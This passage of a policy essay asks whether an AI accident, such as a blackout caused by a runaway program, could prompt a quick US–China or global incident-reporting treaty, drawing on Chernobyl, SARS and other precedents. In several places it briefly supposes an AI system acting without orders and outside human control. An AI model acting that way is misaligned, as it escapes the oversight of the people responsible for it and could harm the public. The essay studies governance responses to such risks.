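Both countries also face the same danger. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, argued before the September summit that no country could survive an uncontrollable superintelligence, and that the two leaders should sign a binding accord with joint early warning of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. The leaders agreed instead on a dialogue and a single sentence about a channel. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser,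 argues more modestly that intense competition is itself a reason for diplomacy, since it would be irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks.

Neither argument has changed Trump's view much. He calls the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An accident might change his mind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes would go on costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao was talking about military systems, and his prediction also implies that several fatal accidents could happen before anyone changed policy.

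Because the two governments have already agreed to set up a channel, they would not have to spend the first weeks after an accident deciding whether to have one. They also know which ministers would handle it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren studied earlier talks between the two countries as precedents, including the 1998 agreement under which their armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They concluded that such talks last if officials hold them regularly, keep the subject narrow and get something useful out of them. Even so, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024 without the two countries having to renegotiate the agreement.

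Governments would also give up little by promising to report incidents. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with exchanges of information that require little of either side, on subjects where the two governments' interests mostly coincide, and building up from there. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns against any enforceable limit on American companies but has no objection to crisis channels, because they "would not constrain American AI development". A president who signed a notification promise would therefore meet little resistance at home. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that such a mechanism was easily within reach for both countries, but he doubted whether they would use it.

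Finally, leaders like to look as if they are in control, and this can produce an announcement quickly. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that their understanding on human control of military AI was among the major achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Vladimir Putin, who joined them for part of the day, said that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI in order to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. But neither Washington nor Beijing has explained which operations the military understanding covers or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. After an accident, the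 wish to show control would produce a statement within days, but not necessarily a text that officials could use.

### The case against

In the blackout example, engineers would at first see only that control systems were failing, and might not know for days whether a runaway program, a criminal gang or a foreign army was responsible. No government mistook the Chernobyl cloud for an attack. But American officials already associate Chinese AI with hostile acts, and Bessent said in the same interview that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Christopher LaRoche sees the risk of such a misunderstanding as the reason to have a channel. But a misunderstanding could also prevent an agreement after an accident, because a president who thinks a rival has blacked out his cities will discuss retaliation before reporting rules.

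The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a deliberate confrontation, and it led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up their hotline within eight months. Ruhl (2024) recalls in the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending urgent messages by telegraph runner, and the ambassador could only hope that the young man would not stop on the way. Both governments concluded that they had nearly gone to war partly because their messages were slow.

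This reply works only if both sides see the event as a near miss. If American intelligence concluded that China had ordered the blackout, or could not rule that out, the talks would probably stop, as the maritime meetings did in 2022. Ruhl does not want to wait for an AI version of the missile crisis, and he is right, since the original could easily have ended in nuclear war.

Another objection is that reporting an incident shows a rival what a government's models can do. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that the United States and China do not need to share model weights, source code, classified data or sensitive military procedures. That proposal concerns tests of AI systems that advise on nuclear and military decisions, but the point also applies to incidents, because a first warning can leave out everything about the model. Fear of disclosure is therefore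 a poor reason not to sign an agreement, though it could well explain why a government that had signed one might later send a warning too vague to be believed.

A more serious problem is that AI has no equivalent to Forsmark, the Swedish nuclear plant that detected Chernobyl's fallout. Instruments abroad would not detect an accident inside a developer's own computers, and governments will not negotiate a treaty in response to an accident they never hear of.

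Everyone would notice an accident large enough to frighten governments, such as a week without electricity, but governments would still need to find out who or what had caused it. The Option Space counts clear attribution among its five conditions for a warning shot to lead to an international agreement. Attribution can take months. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack locked computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, and the American government did not publicly blame North Korea until December. That is longer than governments took in 1986 to adopt both treaties. An AI developer's logs might identify the cause faster, if the developer searched them and told the truth about what it found.

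AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had trusted experts from rival countries and treaty drafts on file. The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, governments would probably have needed years to reach agreement. A veto could have paralysed the Security Council, and the OECD did not include the Soviet Union. Wilkinson and colleagues look at the bodies that have taken up AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the EU and the G20, and think none is yet well suited to handling a global AI crisis. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but it cannot overrule governments and lacks the technical staff to keep up with AI companies.

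The same researchers propose writing the treaties beforehand. According to Chatham House, officials could begin drafting now and leave the disputes over enforcement, costs and sovereignty until governments decide whether to approve the text. They could also extend existing arrangements. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, has crisis procedures that could cover a market crash caused by AI. This advice is sensible and resembles what the IAEA's experts did between 1982 and 1985. However, no international body has published such a draft since the researchers made their proposal in March 2026.

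Governments can sometimes reach agreement quickly in a new forum. The Option Space mentions the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which friendly governments negotiated in 14 months outside the usual disarmament talks. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. The treaty still did a great deal of good because many of the countries where mines were killing people joined, but an AI incident treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the models most likely to cause an incident.

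Competition is the hardest objection to answer. A company that reports an accident may have to stop work while its rivals carry on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the competition is especially hard to manage because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Harjani told The Straits Times that companies on both sides would press for an advantage whatever the governments agreed, and that the private sector's absence from the mechanism was a serious gap. The R Street Institute warns that if the United States limits its own companies, other countries will use the opportunity to overtake it.

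AI companies do have a common interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them, as the owners of nuclear plants feared after Three Mile Island. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a conference in Beijing that almost everyone in the field could agree that AI does not need "a Chernobyl moment", according to Mediafax's *Cercetătorii se tem că ar putea urma o catastrofă globală*. But this common interest gives companies much less reason to report an accident that outsiders have not noticed, because reporting it would create the publicity they fear.

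### How long agreements took after other disasters

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the international chemical weapons watchdog, have made the hopeful case in Time magazine. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. They have, but seldom at the speed of 1986:

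| Event | Agreement | Time from event to agreed text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | June 1963 |
| Torrey Canyon oil spill, March 1967 | Two conventions on oil pollution, November 1969 | 2 years 8 months | 1975 |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | January 1989 |
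| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and Assistance Conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | October 1986 and February 1987 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Convention on preparing for and responding to oil spills, November 1990 | 1 year 8 months | 1995 |
| SARS, global alert in March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 2 years 2 months | June 2007 |
| Covid-19, first reports in December 2019 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Not yet |

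The table overstates how often disasters lead to agreements, because it lists only those that did and leaves out others such as Three Mile Island and the Bhopal gas leak. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, after WannaCry governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies and became clearer about what states should not do to each other's networks, but they did not negotiate a treaty on such conduct.

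In 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker carrying more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto rocks off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. The circumstances were almost ideal for a quick treaty. The source of the oil was clear, two countries had been harmed, and the UN already had a shipping organisation, which took up the matter within two months. The negotiations still lasted until the end of 1969, because governments had to settle who would pay and whether a coastal state could act against a foreign ship on the high seas. One of the resulting conventions made shipowners liable for damage up to a limit. The delegates in Vienna in 1986 left liability out, which is one reason they finished in a summer.

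SARS is the closest parallel to Chernobyl. It appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the Chinese government did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. It infected about 8,000 people in nearly thirty countries and killed almost 800. At the time, international rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. As with reactor accidents, officials had already been working on better rules. WHO's member states had asked for a revision in 1995, but it had made little progress by 2003.

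The revised rules require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event could become an international emergency. They also allow WHO to act on information from other sources, such as news reports, and to ask the government for confirmation. The Notification Convention gives the IAEA no such power. A similar rule in an AI agreement would partly make up for the lack of an outside detector like the Forsmark plant, because a hacked hospital or a security firm could raise the alarm and the developer's government would have to respond.

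Covid-19 tested the rule. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff came across a notice from the health authorities in Wuhan. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day and received an answer on 3 January. That delay was much shorter than the three months of 2002 and 2003, though Chinese laboratories then held back the virus's genetic sequence for about another week.

The response to Covid-19 is the strongest evidence that even a very large disaster may not bring a quick treaty. The pandemic killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy, and the World Health Organization (WHO), with its own lawyers and scientists, was available to host the talks. Governments did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, and they missed their first deadline in May 2024. The United States left the talks in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. The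 other governments adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025 without settling its most contentious part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous germs and who receives the vaccines made from them. No country can sign the agreement until WHO's member states adopt the annex, which they hoped to do in May 2026 at the earliest. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, which usually takes years, so it does not yet bind any country.

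The danger did not help because countries shared it unequally. Poorer countries wanted vaccines in return for their samples, and countries with large drug companies did not want to promise them. Countries are similarly divided over AI. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many developing countries care more about getting access to the technology than about restricting it. In a worldwide negotiation on AI accidents, they would have good reason to ask for computing power or technical help in return for signing.

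The other cases are more encouraging. The ozone treaty succeeded, according to The Option Space, because nearly everything it needed existed before scientists discovered the hole. Its drafters had an institution to work in, and the chemical company DuPont, which had opposed regulation, had developed profitable substitutes for the harmful gases. The Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska, and the pollution stayed in American waters. G7 leaders still discussed oil spills at their summit four months later, and a convention followed that requires ships to report spills and asks governments to help one another. It is similar to the two 1986 conventions. So an accident can lead to an agreement without crossing a border if a powerful country wants one, and a serious AI accident is quite likely to begin in the United States.

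### The conditions of 1986 in December 2026

Governments agreed fastest on the hotline and the nuclear conventions, which mainly organised communication and help. A promise to report AI accidents would do the same, so it meets the condition of light obligations. The two governments could lighten those obligations further by excluding near misses and military systems, as the delegates in Vienna excluded nuclear weapons.

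Some draft wording for an AI agreement also exists, but rival governments have not worked on it together, whereas Soviet and American experts had worked together on the nuclear guidelines before Chernobyl. The closest American equivalent for AI is the voluntary guidance on control incidents from October 2026, and Chinese officials had no part in it. Researchers' proposals would save the drafters some time, but the two sides would be arguing for the first time about what counts as an incident.

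The choice of forum depends on how many countries take part. Two governments can negotiate without an international secretariat, and Bessent and He Lifeng already meet. For a worldwide agreement, governments would first have to agree on a host. China would prefer the United Nations. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and has taken the United States out of the WHO.

In 1986 the country that had caused the accident was eager to repair its reputation. Trump would have a similar motive if an American model caused the blackout, and so would the companies. The Standard points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both face pressure from upcoming stock market listings that could value them at over a trillion dollars. Investors would want reassurance, as the buyers of nuclear power did. But Trump could provide it without China, by announcing new tests for American companies or a new accord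 with them.

Relations between the United States and China are friendlier than one might expect, at least between their leaders. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), thought that the Republicans' losses in the November elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. But Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not alter the American choice to compete with China, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected a more confrontational period once the new Congress meets in January (both quoted in The Straits Times). Gorbachev was already seeking better relations with the West when Chernobyl exploded, so an agreement suited his policy, whereas an agreement on AI incidents would have to survive a worsening dispute over chips.

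The most important missing condition is public alarm in many countries at once, with an obvious source. No AI accident has caused this. If one did, several of the other conditions would become easier to meet, because officials would find a forum and a draft agreement. But the source of an AI accident might not be as easy to trace as that of a radioactive cloud.

### Warnings, help and safety rules

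The most likely result is a written promise by the United States and China to tell each other about serious AI incidents. If an accident harmed people in at least one of the two countries, and investigators showed convincingly that an AI system had acted without orders, there would be perhaps a two-in-three chance that the two governments would publish such a promise within six months. If either government suspected an attack, the chance would fall well below half. The text would probably be a short memorandum, like the one that set up the US-Soviet hotline in 1963, which a president can sign without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. It would name contact offices and roughly define which incidents count, but each side would judge for itself whether an event was serious enough to report.

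A notification agreement open to all countries would probably take two years or more. The health regulations took that long after SARS, even though their negotiators had a host organisation and eight years of preparatory work. In the meantime, countries like Australia, which run American models but are not part of the US–China talks, would do better to ask Washington for bilateral promises.

An assistance scheme is less likely to follow quickly. AI has nothing like the 1984 guidelines to build on, and the two most powerful countries would not want each other's engineers in their networks. There might also be little pressure to write a scheme, because help would arrive without one. Brazil received help after the Goiânia accident without having ratified either convention, and American companies would send software fixes to an allied country in a blackout even if no treaty required it. Wilkinson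 and colleagues recommend preparing networks of experts, procedures for shutting down models and ways to distribute fixes. Governments could build these gradually with their allies, and a worldwide agreement might one day bring them together in one text.

Binding safety rules are the least likely, and an accident would probably not bring them within a year or two. They would affect the advantage both countries are competing for, and each would need to check that the other was complying. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. The R Street Institute opposes even negotiating towards them and points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of navies, also began with harmless talks. Countries competed less over reactor safety than they do over AI, yet governments took eight years after Chernobyl to adopt a convention that relies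 on peer review.

The ozone treaty suggests that industry support could speed up an agreement. DuPont changed sides when it stood to gain from regulation, and AI companies might do the same if rules also held back their foreign competitors. Some politicians already want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. Congress can bind American companies without waiting for China. The quickest reforms after Three Mile Island were also domestic. American power companies founded their inspection institute in December 1979, nine months after the accident.
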